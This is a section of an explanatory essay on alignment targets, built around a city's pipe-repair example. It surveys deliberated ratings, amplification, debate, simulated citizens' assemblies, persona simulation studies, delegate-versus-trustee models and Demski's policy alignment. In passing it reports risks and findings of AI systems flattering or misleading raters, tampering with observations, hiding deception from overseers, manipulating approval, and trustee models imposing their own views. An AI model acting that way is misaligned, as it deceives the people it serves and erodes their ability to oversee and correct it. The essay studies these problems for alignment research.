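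Farquhar and colleagues reply that this addresses flattery, a single-step exploit, but risks allowing multi-step ones, because a system rated on outcomes can gain by arranging outcomes that look good. They consider it safer for future superhuman systems to keep ratings based on foresight and to deal with flattery separately, for instance by giving overseers better tools for checking what the system tells them.

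Each side's experiments suit its own remedy. In the shop, the assistant could mislead customers but could not change whether a television had 8K resolution, so the outcome was more trustworthy than the customers' forecast. In Camera Dropbox, the agent could tamper with the camera but not with the overseer's judgement, so the overseer's forecast was more trustworthy than the observed outcome. Neither experiment included a system that could influence both the forecast and the observed outcome.

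In a comment on the blog post, Farquhar's co-author Rohin Shah recommended letting the overseer of an agent that uses a computer see the immediate result of each action. The overseer could then notice that a click had opened a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page. This compromise gives feedback on simple mistakes without rewarding the agent for anything that happens later.

For the pipes, the choice depends on what the raters see afterwards. If they see only how content residents are in twenty years, they will favour the reassuring reports. If they see the true condition of the pipes, they will favour the repair, provided the system had no influence over the inspection. But the council has to decide now, so any hindsight must come from a simulation. The council would then be comparing an engineer's forecast with a simulator's, and would need to know how accurate each has been and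 whether the system could have influenced either.

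## Predicting what people would say after more thought

Under step-by-step approval, the city repairs its pipes only if the overseer foresees that the mains will burst, and most residents don't. Residents could still have the final say if the system predicted their *deliberated rating*, the one they would give after more time, information, argument or help. Christiano's approval-directed agent is already meant to do this, since it predicts what its overseer would say after long consideration.

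Suppose 100 randomly chosen residents spend a weekend questioning engineers, reading records from other towns and arguing about the three plans.

| Policy | Ordinary rating | Rating after the weekend | Value over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 55 | 72 | 80 |
| Postpone | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Postpone and publish reassuring reports | 80 | 15 | 20 |

If a system maximises the ratings from the weekend, it repairs the pipes, so its regret is zero. The residents have learned how soon the mains will burst, but what they care about may not have changed.

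The city can't hold such a weekend for every plan, so it needs a predictor for the thousands that no assembly will discuss. For each of these, the predictor has to estimate what an assembly would conclude if it did discuss the plan.

### Plenty of quick ratings, few slow ones

Ratings that people give after careful thought take a long time to collect. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a video lecture whose errors people find only after five hours of fact-checking. In 1,000 hours, people could produce 200 such ratings or 120,000 that take thirty seconds each. Developers will therefore have mostly quick ratings, and the predictor must learn from a few slow ones how ratings change with more thought.

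Suppose a city collects both kinds of rating for parks and bus routes, and finds that

slow rating = 5 + 0.9 × quick rating.

For the pipe repair, this formula turns a quick rating of 55 into a prediction of 54.5, but residents would give it 72 after a real weekend of deliberation. The data on parks don't show that first impressions of pipes are wrong, because first impressions of parks are mostly right. The city can test the formula on plans that residents have already deliberated about, but it least needs predictions for those plans. If the goal is to predict what residents would say after ten years of study, nobody has a correct answer to test against.

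### Fifteen seconds against four minutes

Evans and colleagues built a dataset to study this problem. In one task, volunteers estimated the probability that statements about quantities were true, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms." They had 15 seconds to answer, then another minute and a further three minutes to revise. In the other task, they had up to eight minutes in total to judge claims by American politicians and could search the web. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

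The algorithms had to predict each person's final answer. In the hardest version, the researchers removed 97 per cent of the slow judgements from the training data but kept many of the quick ones. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Quantities, all slow judgements | Quantities, 3% of them | Politics, all slow judgements | Politics, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
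| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network that models people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With few slow judgements, the regression reduced the error by 17 per cent for quantities and 7 per cent for politics, compared with always predicting 50 per cent. It did not use the wording of the question or the identity of the person answering, so it could not make useful predictions about a question that nobody had answered yet, such as one about a city's new plan.

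Predicting the true answer with certainty gave the worst results, because people often remain unsure after a few minutes. A method that used the truth but allowed for this doubt had the lowest error of all for politics. For each true statement, it predicted the average probability that people gave to true statements, and it did the same for false ones. The facts therefore help in predicting deliberated judgements, but a predictor also has to reproduce the doubts and mistakes that remain after deliberation.

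Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had serious flaws. The slow judgements were only slightly better than the quick ones, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn which kinds of question were difficult. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether such prediction is possible, especially as today's language models contain far more information about whales and politicians than those algorithms did.

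A developer can also help people reflect while collecting their ratings. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model led each of 30 participants through a dialogue in which they criticised an agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted. A second model then used the dialogue to predict that person's ratings. It was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a similar predictor without the dialogue.

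### Helping the rater with copies of the model

*Amplification* produces slow judgements by giving people help instead of more time. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model itself:

1. A person receives a hard question and puts smaller questions to the current model.
2. The person combines the replies into an answer.
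3. Developers train the model to give that answer directly.
4. The person receives new questions and consults the improved model.

A resident rating a plan to postpone a pipe repair might ask the model how fast the iron is corroding, how much a burst main costs and who would pay. After training, the model predicts the rating the resident reached with this help. In the next round, the resident can ask harder questions, such as how the plan compares with another town's.

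Suppose the first model imitates one person working alone, and in each later round a person asks the previous model three questions. The second model then imitates the work of four people, one person and three helpers, and the third imitates the work of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. After ten such rounds, the model imitates the work of 88,573 people. If each person works for ten minutes, the final answer represents nearly 15,000 hours of thought, although nobody thinks for longer than ten minutes. With perfect training and unlimited rounds, the process approaches an endless tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

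Every training example is an answer a real person gave with help, so developers can measure the prediction error in each round. But a low error doesn't show that the help was sound. If the model gives the resident a wrong lifespan for iron mains in the local soil, such as 150 years, the resident's rating will reflect the error, and the next model will learn to predict the mistaken rating.

Hubinger notes that the result depends on who the people are and how they answer. The method also requires that people can break hard problems into easier ones, which may fail if a solution needs sudden insight. A model that chooses its replies for their effects might give simpler, less useful ones to make the person easier to predict. The same incentive can lead a forecaster to influence public opinion. In Hubinger's version, the person being helped regularly inspects the model for deception, but a deceptive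 model might be able to hide it.

Splitting a question into smaller ones is more promising for facts than for values. If a resident wrongly believes the pipes are new, the answer to one of the smaller questions can correct the mistake. But if everyone answering the questions gives too little weight to harm twenty years away, the final answer will too.

### Two advocates and a judge

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sets a more ambitious target, the answer people would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time, and help in noticing their biases. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. The paper proposes approximating it through a debate in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner.

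In its example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The system recommending Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can judge both. The hope is that when both sides argue as well as possible, the most convincing arguments are true and useful.

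The paper suggests that debate may improve judges' decisions only if they are good enough to recognise misleading arguments. Judges with strong biases might reward arguments that flatter those biases, and debate would then make their decisions worse. The paper therefore calls for experiments in which people play the AI systems. It also raises doubts about whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people.

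Where people still disagree, it suggests that an AI can usually do nothing and leave more time for deliberation. This is sensible for many irreversible actions. But for the pipes, doing nothing means postponing the repair, and the deliberation was supposed to prevent that delay.

### Simulated citizens' assemblies

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested applying the idea to questions on which people's values differ. He started from the mini-public, a small group of randomly selected citizens who study an issue and reach a decision. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, so nobody could convene one for each of the millions of value judgements an AI system makes.

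Leike would collect difficult questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to a controversial request. People from varied backgrounds would discuss them with help from an AI assistant, which would supply facts and suggest compromises. Each participant would also write a page or two about their upbringing, politics and moral convictions. Developers would then train a language model to imitate what each participant said, given that participant's written background. For a new question, copies of the model given different backgrounds would simulate a discussion, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise would determine the answer.

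Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that a user could press to object. This would start a simulated assembly, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the assembly disagreed with the reply, the case could go to people for review. Important decisions would still involve real people throughout.

He considers three ways to measure success. The usual training loss mostly measures whether the model predicts people's exact words, which hardly matters here. Participants could rate how well the model represents them, but someone may feel well represented by a simulation that reaches the wrong conclusion. The best measure is whether simulated assemblies reach the same decisions as real ones, but it is the most expensive because each test requires a real assembly.

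Leike also asks how to make simulated citizens better informed without changing their values. Real people's values tend to change as they become more educated, so keeping a simulated citizen's values fixed may make the simulation less realistic. He provisionally suggests representing people's present values and repeating the recorded discussions when real people change their minds, which would limit moral progress to the pace of human progress.

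He acknowledges that much depends on the voting rule, that language models may reproduce stereotypes, and that nobody would be accountable for a bad decision. He also notes that it was hard to get models to imitate people changing their minds.

### Predicting what each member of a group will support

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses predicted ratings to help real people deliberate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

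Each member of a small group, usually five people, spends five minutes privately writing down their opinion. One language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse. A second model, a rating predictor, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the leading statements to the group. Members rank them and criticise the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to write new drafts.

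Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a trained human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants, who could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. In three further groups of experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. The system therefore uses predictions well enough to be useful, but these figures depend on both the drafting and the predictions, so they don't show how often the predictor ranks statements as people do.

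The predictor also has an easier target than a deliberated rating, because it predicts how people will react to a statement within minutes of giving their own opinion. The group's real rankings then immediately correct the result. Without that correction, a city that used such a predictor to choose a pipe plan might get a carefully worded statement that everyone can endorse because it leaves out the repair date.

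Participants' views moved closer together after they used the machine, which did not happen when people simply exchanged opinions. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the AI caused the shifts. But participants' later ratings depend partly on statements the system selected to win their approval, so those ratings are not an independent test of the system.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

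Leike's assemblies go further by replacing the participants with language models. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models can fill this role. They gave each model 640 profiles of imaginary South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked it to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions as each person would. They then compared the models' choices with real answers from national surveys.

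For the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of simulated people choosing a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups, with group averages ranging from 21 to 40 points. Over all respondents, the average gap was 31 points, whereas predicting an even split on every question would have missed by only 9. The simulated people were often nearly unanimous when the public was divided. On housing, for example, 98 per cent of them chose one option, compared with 53 per cent of real respondents.

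The model also did poorly at predicting which groups would be more supportive, getting the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. Among simulated people aged 60 or over, 32 per cent favoured stricter enforcement to tackle environmental problems, compared with 53 per cent of real people that age. Five other models did about as badly, with average gaps of 23 to 31 points.

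More detailed profiles did not help much. The gap was 41 points with no profile, 30 with age, sex, education and region, and 31 with a full life story. Differences between simulated people in the same demographic group also almost disappeared. When the researchers used the original questionnaires, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options nearly half the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent of the time for two real people matched the same way.

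Averages can hide these failures, since errors about different people may cancel out. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues that predictions need testing against new answers from the people they are meant to represent. People also contradict themselves, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points to research that compares a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a model that matches 72 per cent has reached nine-tenths of the accuracy that could reasonably be expected. The same paper reports industry tests in which accuracy fell as the target group became narrower, so the small groups that a city might most easily overlook may also be the hardest to simulate.

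In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) suggest replacing demographic labels with a short description of a person's values. One model writes the description from examples of the person's ratings, and a second uses it to predict new ratings. People can at least read and dispute this description, whereas they can't correct a prediction based only on their age and region.

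### Changing simulated minds

To predict how people would rate a policy after deliberation, a model has to predict how their opinions would change, not just match their present ones. Deliberative polls can test this, because the organisers survey a representative group before and after giving it balanced information and time for discussion.

Jang and colleagues simulated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 simulated participants on real people's survey records, which included age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows the share in favour of resuming among those who took a side.

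| Participants | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Six language models | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

After discussion, a majority favored stopping construction in all six models' simulations, the opposite of the real panel's conclusion. Using the real panel's first answers as the prediction would have missed the final share by about 2 points, while the closest simulated discussion missed by 10. All six models correctly stated the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but they did not accurately simulate the panelists who made it.

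In the tests on the survey questions, opinions ended up in nearly the same place whether simulated participants discussed the questions with one another or each saw only its own earlier remarks. Merely restating a participant's starting position made it far less likely to change sides. A reader of the discussion transcripts would probably still think the arguments had changed participants' minds, because participants replied to one another, gave reasons for both sides and often switched positions.

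The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The real panel met for three days and could question experts, while the simulated participants read short summaries and spoke three times. Jang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning. Better simulations may be possible, but a plausible transcript is not evidence that a simulation is accurate.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, found similar problems when they used models to simulate America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. The real voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Five models played the same voters and read balanced briefings. Hostility rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1, barely changed with DeepSeek V3, and fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points with the other three models, about five to seven times the drop among real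 voters.

GPT-5.1 was furthest off for independents, whose hostility fell by 0.26 points in reality but rose by 0.69 in the simulation, and closest for Democrats. In another test, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility still fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a shift in the right direction doesn't show that a model has responded to the arguments. The comparison between simulated and real voters isn't exact, because the real voters also discussed the issues with one another.

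Using AI to inform real people may work better than simulating them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models, for ten minutes on average. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls. Their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, while those of a control group that discussed travel did not.

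Ten minutes with a chatbot might therefore be a cheap way to approximate some of the ratings people would give after deliberation. However, the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, whereas the deliberative polls did. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the polls. A model could learn to produce the same shifts in opinion through methods unrelated to good deliberation.

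### What a fully informed self would want

Even if an AI could perfectly predict how people would rate policies after more thought, it would be unclear whether those ratings track people's interests. Some philosophers have argued that they do by definition. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want them to want in their actual situation. Philosophers call such theories *ideal-adviser* theories.

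The adviser says what it wants for the actual person, not for itself. For example, a fully informed version of a resident already knows which mains are about to burst, so it doesn't need an inspection, but it would still want the actual resident to have one. A rating predictor built on this theory would have to predict what fully informed people would recommend to their less informed selves.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extended a related idea to humanity as a whole. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a version in which a very advanced AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act only to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would predictably agree.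 For example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips but disagree about what the AI should do instead. The proposal is meant only for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal. Leike calls his simulated assemblies a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition.

These theories explain how someone can be wrong about their own good. They also avoid imposing another person's values, because the final authority is a version of the person concerned. David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 questioned whether that version could have such authority.

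Rosati objects that full information could make the adviser a stranger to the person being advised. Vividly understanding thousands of possible lives would change someone's temperament and concerns as well as their beliefs. A resident who loves a quiet street might come to find quiet streets unbearable. It is not obvious why the actual resident should accept advice from this changed self any more than from a neighbour. Designers could require the adviser to keep certain traits, but they would then have to decide which traits matter, and more information cannot settle that question.

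Sobel doubts that one adviser could properly compare all the lives a person might lead. The adviser may have to experience a life to know what it is like, and some experiences are incompatible. Someone who remembers losing a home to a flood cannot also know what it is like never to have worried about floods. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how it experiences the later ones.

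### When the order of learning matters

On purely factual questions, an ideal reasoner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose the odds that a pipe will burst are 1 to 1. The result of a corrosion test triples them, and the result of a pressure test halves them. The final odds are 1.5 to 1 whichever test comes first, because 3 × ½ equals ½ × 3.

When experiences change what people care about, the order of those experiences can affect the final rating. Imagine that a resident spends a month with a family whose home has flooded and a month with a shopkeeper whose street is closed for repairs. If the resident meets the family first, the closed street seems a minor nuisance, and after both months the resident rates the repair 85. If the resident meets the shopkeeper first, they come to sympathise with people harmed by public works, and after both months they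 rate it 60.

A predictor trained equally on both orders would minimise squared error by predicting 72.5, a rating the resident wouldn't give in either case. Whoever chooses the order can move the resident's rating by 25 points without saying anything false. Choosing the experts at a weekend assembly, or the first article an AI assistant recommends, can influence ratings in the same way.

Developers could repeat a deliberation with different orders, speakers and starting materials, and rely on the result only where the conclusions agree. Leike similarly suggests rerunning a simulated assembly with different participants. Yudkowsky's requirement that most people agree has a related purpose. If residents favour the repair after every version of the weekend, the city has a good reason to go ahead. But if their verdict depends on whom they met first, improving the predictor won't reveal a single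 considered opinion.

### A few hours at a desk

Christiano raised a practical version of the stranger problem when he described the approval-directed agent. According to Arbital, he worried that an overseer who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation.

He therefore preferred to ask what the overseer would say after "a few hours" of thought, perhaps at a desk under completely normal conditions. Thinking for that long is unlikely to change anyone's values much. The resulting answer is also easier to predict than one reached after a century of thought, and developers can check some of the predictions by letting people think for a few hours and then asking them.

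A few hours may be enough because the overseer has to judge an action, not the whole future. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* illustrates this with an AI that must choose between two boxes, one containing a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given what the AI knows. Similarly, to evaluate a pipe plan, residents would need to understand the system's evidence about corrosion, but they wouldn't have to settle what an ideal city would look like in a thousand years.

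That standard still becomes demanding when the AI knows much more than its overseers. People must do some of the reflecting themselves to train a predictor, and Christiano had in mind periods of about a week with help from existing AI systems. He considered it an open question whether this would inform people well enough to judge the AI's decisions. He also warned that a system trained on people's reactions might propose actions that distort their judgement as soon as they see the proposals, so studying the proposals for a week could mislead them more than a quick glance would.

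## Predicting people's interests instead of their approval

A system that predicts residents' ratings copies their mistakes, however long they deliberate. A system could instead estimate how each plan would affect people's lives. In the pipe example, it would try to predict the twenty-year values of 80, 40 and 20, and would choose the repair even if every resident rated it lowest.

The city can check a predicted rating by asking residents, but it would have to wait twenty years to check a prediction of a policy's value over twenty years, and even then people may disagree about what to measure. The system's builders have to decide what people's interests are, what counts as evidence about them, and when an estimate of those interests should take priority over what people say.

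### Six things an AI could serve

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible goals for an AI that works for someone.

| Goal | What the AI does | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally says | King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend something misinformed or harmful |
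| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and those who have had little may expect little |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | An informed person can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | People's interests conflict, and this goal doesn't say how to weigh them |
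| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society sees it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

An ordinary rating is evidence of what people prefer now, and a deliberated rating is meant to reveal their informed preferences. Interests differ from both because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. Gabriel thinks they have many merits as a goal. Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, but most people accept that it includes health, security, shelter, education and social relationships, and researchers can collect data on these. A city could estimate how many people each pipe plan would make ill and how many days residents would go without water.

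Gabriel nevertheless considers interests incomplete as a goal. It may be in a society's interest to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot, but that doesn't make it right. He suggests using interests as a limit, so that an AI may not damage them. A city could apply this by rejecting any plan likely to poison the water, even a popular one, and letting residents choose among the rest. To choose an AI's principles more generally, Gabriel looks for a fair procedure that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

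### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar question about elected representatives. A *delegate* does what constituents say they prefer, and a *trustee* does what he or she thinks is in their interest. Edmund Burke made the best-known case for the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He thought a representative who gave up that judgment to follow their opinion would betray them. A trustee deciding what to do about a town's pipes could spend months studying corrosion, which few residents have time to do.

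The first argument for the delegate is that residents know their own lives best, including how much closing a street would hurt them. A representative who overrules them may also be mistaken or self-interested. James Madison warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Voters can at least remove a bad trustee at the next election, but an AI trustee would need some other check.

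Most AI systems that represent people are delegates, partly because delegates are easier to test. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, uses data from an online experiment in Brazil to test whether personalised "digital twins" can predict people's views on proposals they have not yet evaluated. Researchers can check a twin's predictions against the answers people later give, but they have no comparable answers for checking a trustee's judgement of someone's interests.

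Some researchers now want AI assistants to act more like trustees. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate satisfaction neglects people's relationships, agency and capacity to think for themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, proposes a compromise in which companies offer an opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. The company would state the mode's objectives, and users could overrule its advice. That works for an individual who can ignore the advice, but a city's residents share the same pipes and cannot opt out of the plan it adopts. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who would have the standing to define flourishing, and to whom a system would be accountable if it failed some groups.

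### A hundred invented voters

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in both roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then asked four models to vote on their behalf on fifteen policy topics. Ten topics were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five, which were carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each topic appeared in two opposite wordings.

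As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person, from 0 to 100. In one version it gave separate scores for six five-year periods, covering thirty years, and the researchers calculated

total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last. The trustee voted "yes" if "yes" had the higher total. With α = 1, all periods count equally, and a lower α gives less weight to later ones.

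Suppose a model scored the pipe repair for one resident as follows:

| Years | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| No repair | 70 | 65 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The repair wins 400 to 280 with α = 1 but loses 97.5 to about 124 with α = 0.5. The outcome changes at an α of about 0.7, which corresponds to discounting the future by about 7 per cent a year. The same forecast can therefore support either decision, depending on the α someone chooses.

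The other version used just two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term. In one of the study's examples, Claude voted on universal healthcare for Maria, a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As a delegate, it predicted that she would vote no because of her belief in limited government. As a trustee, it gave "yes" 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" 75 and 50. If α is now the weight on the short term, the totals are

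- yes: 55α + 70(1 − α)
- no: 75α + 50(1 − α)

With equal weights, both options score 62.5. If the long term gets 80 per cent of the weight, "yes" wins by 67 to 55, and the trustee votes against the position it expects Maria to take. But Maria may oppose the policy on principle while knowing that it would benefit her, and it isn't obvious how a score for personal benefit could account for that belief.

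### Better judgement or the model's own opinion?

The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a biography. The table shows how often the votes on contested topics matched that default view.

| Model | As a delegate | As a trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

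Support for more immigration, which all four models favoured by default, rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The change was largest for voters whose politics differed most from the models'. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the models' default 19 per cent of the time under delegates and 62 per cent under trustees, while for Democrats the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. The shift was also much larger for voters earning under $50,000 than for those earning over $100,000.

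On topics with an expert consensus, trustees usually moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Agreement with experts rose by 17 points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku, but fell for GPT-4o mini. Fulay and colleagues conclude that a trustee can make better-informed decisions where the facts are well understood, but with more bias where they are not.

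A simpler explanation fits the results equally well, which is that the models ignored the voter and repeated their own opinions. On the consensus topics, their default opinions already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases. (In the exception, Claude Sonnet rejected a statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe, though it also rejected a ban.) Repeating those opinions would therefore look like good judgement on these topics and bias on the contested ones. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need to test topics on which a model's default is wrong and see whether reasoning about a person's interests moves it towards the experts.

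The trustees' votes also give some reason to doubt that the models weighed individual interests. Each model considered what would benefit society as a whole for its default view, but was supposed to consider one person as a trustee. The two views should sometimes differ, since a policy can help most people and harm a few. Yet GPT-4o, as a long-term trustee, voted for a statement supporting universal healthcare on behalf of practically all 100 voters.

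GPT-4o mini seems to have had a cruder bias towards whatever the statement proposed. As a trustee, it voted on behalf of every voter to allow genetically modified food, but when the statement was reworded as a ban, it voted for the ban in 97 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did better, since its votes on healthcare and immigration moved towards its default in both wordings.

The voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real votes or the trustees served real interests. All four models are also old by late-2026 standards. The larger models differed more between the two roles than the smaller ones did, but we can't infer from this how current models would behave. The study does show that telling a model to act in a person's interest can give the model's own politics more influence.

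### When the AI and the people disagree about the facts

A trustee replaces people's forecasts with its own. Demski argues against this in *Policy Alignment*, a 2018 post, even for an AI that has learned people's values perfectly. In standard decision theory, a person rates an action by adding up, over all its possible outcomes,

(probability of the outcome) × (how good the outcome is).

Demski thinks a helper should choose the action that scores highest under the person's own probabilities and values. *Value learning*, the more common proposal, would instead combine the person's values with the AI's probabilities.

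One reason to keep beliefs and values together is that choices alone cannot separate them. Suppose two residents, Ann and Ben, would each lose 2 points from the disruption of having their main repaired. Ann thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her main will burst and that she would lose 100 points if it did. Ben thinks the chance is 10 per cent but that he would lose only 10 points. Each expects to lose 1 point without the repair, so both refuse it. If the AI correctly estimates the chance at 10 per cent for both, the repair would save Ann 10 points on average and Ben only 1. The AI should therefore repair Ann's main but not Ben's, but it cannot tell the two cases apart from the refusals alone.

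Offering them a bet on a burst doesn't settle the matter if Ben simply cares less about everything that happens after a burst, including winning the bet. Demski cites a mathematical result from Jeffrey and Bolker that even knowing what someone would choose in every hypothetical situation doesn't uniquely determine their probabilities and values. A commenter replies that the difference is still real, because new information changes probabilities but shouldn't change idealised values. A city could show both residents a corrosion test and see whose rating changes. This would help in practice, though real people's values can change along with their beliefs.

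The two kinds of helper act differently when people and the AI expect different results. Suppose an AI can apply a new lining to the pipes. Everyone agrees that success would add 80 points and failure would subtract 200, but there is no time to test the lining first.

| Whose forecast | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's | 95% | 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 200 = 66 |
| The residents' | 20% | 0.20 × 80 − 0.80 × 200 = −144 |

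A value-learning AI applies the lining, while Demski's helper leaves the pipes alone because the residents would not want it to act. Demski accepts that the situation is unusual, since a value learner might also know that people want a say in big decisions and might set up safeguards in advance.

The commenter objects that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if it has no chance to explain and its owner would rather it didn't. On this view, people need nothing more from an AI than true beliefs and the right values, and they should insist on their own judgement only because a real AI might have learned the wrong values.

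Demski answers that whether the AI should act depends on how much its owner trusts it. People who think the AI is reliable about lottery tickets will want it to buy them whenever it is confident, so by their own beliefs it should, while people with good reason to think it unreliable will not want it to. The same applies to the lining. If residents know that the AI's forecasts of this kind come true as often as it says, they should raise their estimate to about 95 per cent, and the helper can go ahead. If they have seen half of its confident forecasts fail, the expected value is −60, so the helper should not go ahead.

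The lottery example is persuasive because it assumes that the AI knows the numbers. Residents can see that an AI is confident, but they can't tell whether it is overconfident until the results arrive. Under Demski's rule, an AI forgoes some good plans to avoid acting on false confidence. It can still do more than its owner could, by searching through more plans or using forecasting methods that people trust. But an AI can't easily earn trust in its twenty-year forecasts through its record, because few of them have been tested yet. It could also win trust by persuasion, and the commenter worries that it could then manipulate people's approval.

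### Preferences as evidence

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether satisfying preferences should be the goal. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons. A preference is therefore evidence of what someone cares about, and it can be poor evidence if the person was misinformed or had learned to put up with bad conditions. For example, a resident who has always had brown tap water may rate it acceptable.

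What we can infer from a rating also depends on what raters were asked to judge. Raters who help train chatbots usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether it is good for them or for the world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but many of them might also think that such a model should not exist. Similarly, if residents give a report 80 for being reassuring, that doesn't show they think the city should publish it.

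Using a single number to rate a policy also assumes that people can always weigh one good against another. Suppose a resident cannot decide between saving a row of old trees and laying a safer pipe beneath them, and rates both plans 50. If the resident considers the plans equally good, adding a £10 discount on the water bill to one of them would settle the choice, but if the resident cannot compare them, the discount would change nothing. The ratings are the same in both cases, but an adviser should respond differently, and in the second case should probably help the resident think instead of picking a plan.

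Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training each AI system to meet the standards of its role. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what a person values, leaves hard choices to that person and refuses to harm others. The people affected would negotiate the standards. Ratings would still help teach a model what those standards mean in practice.

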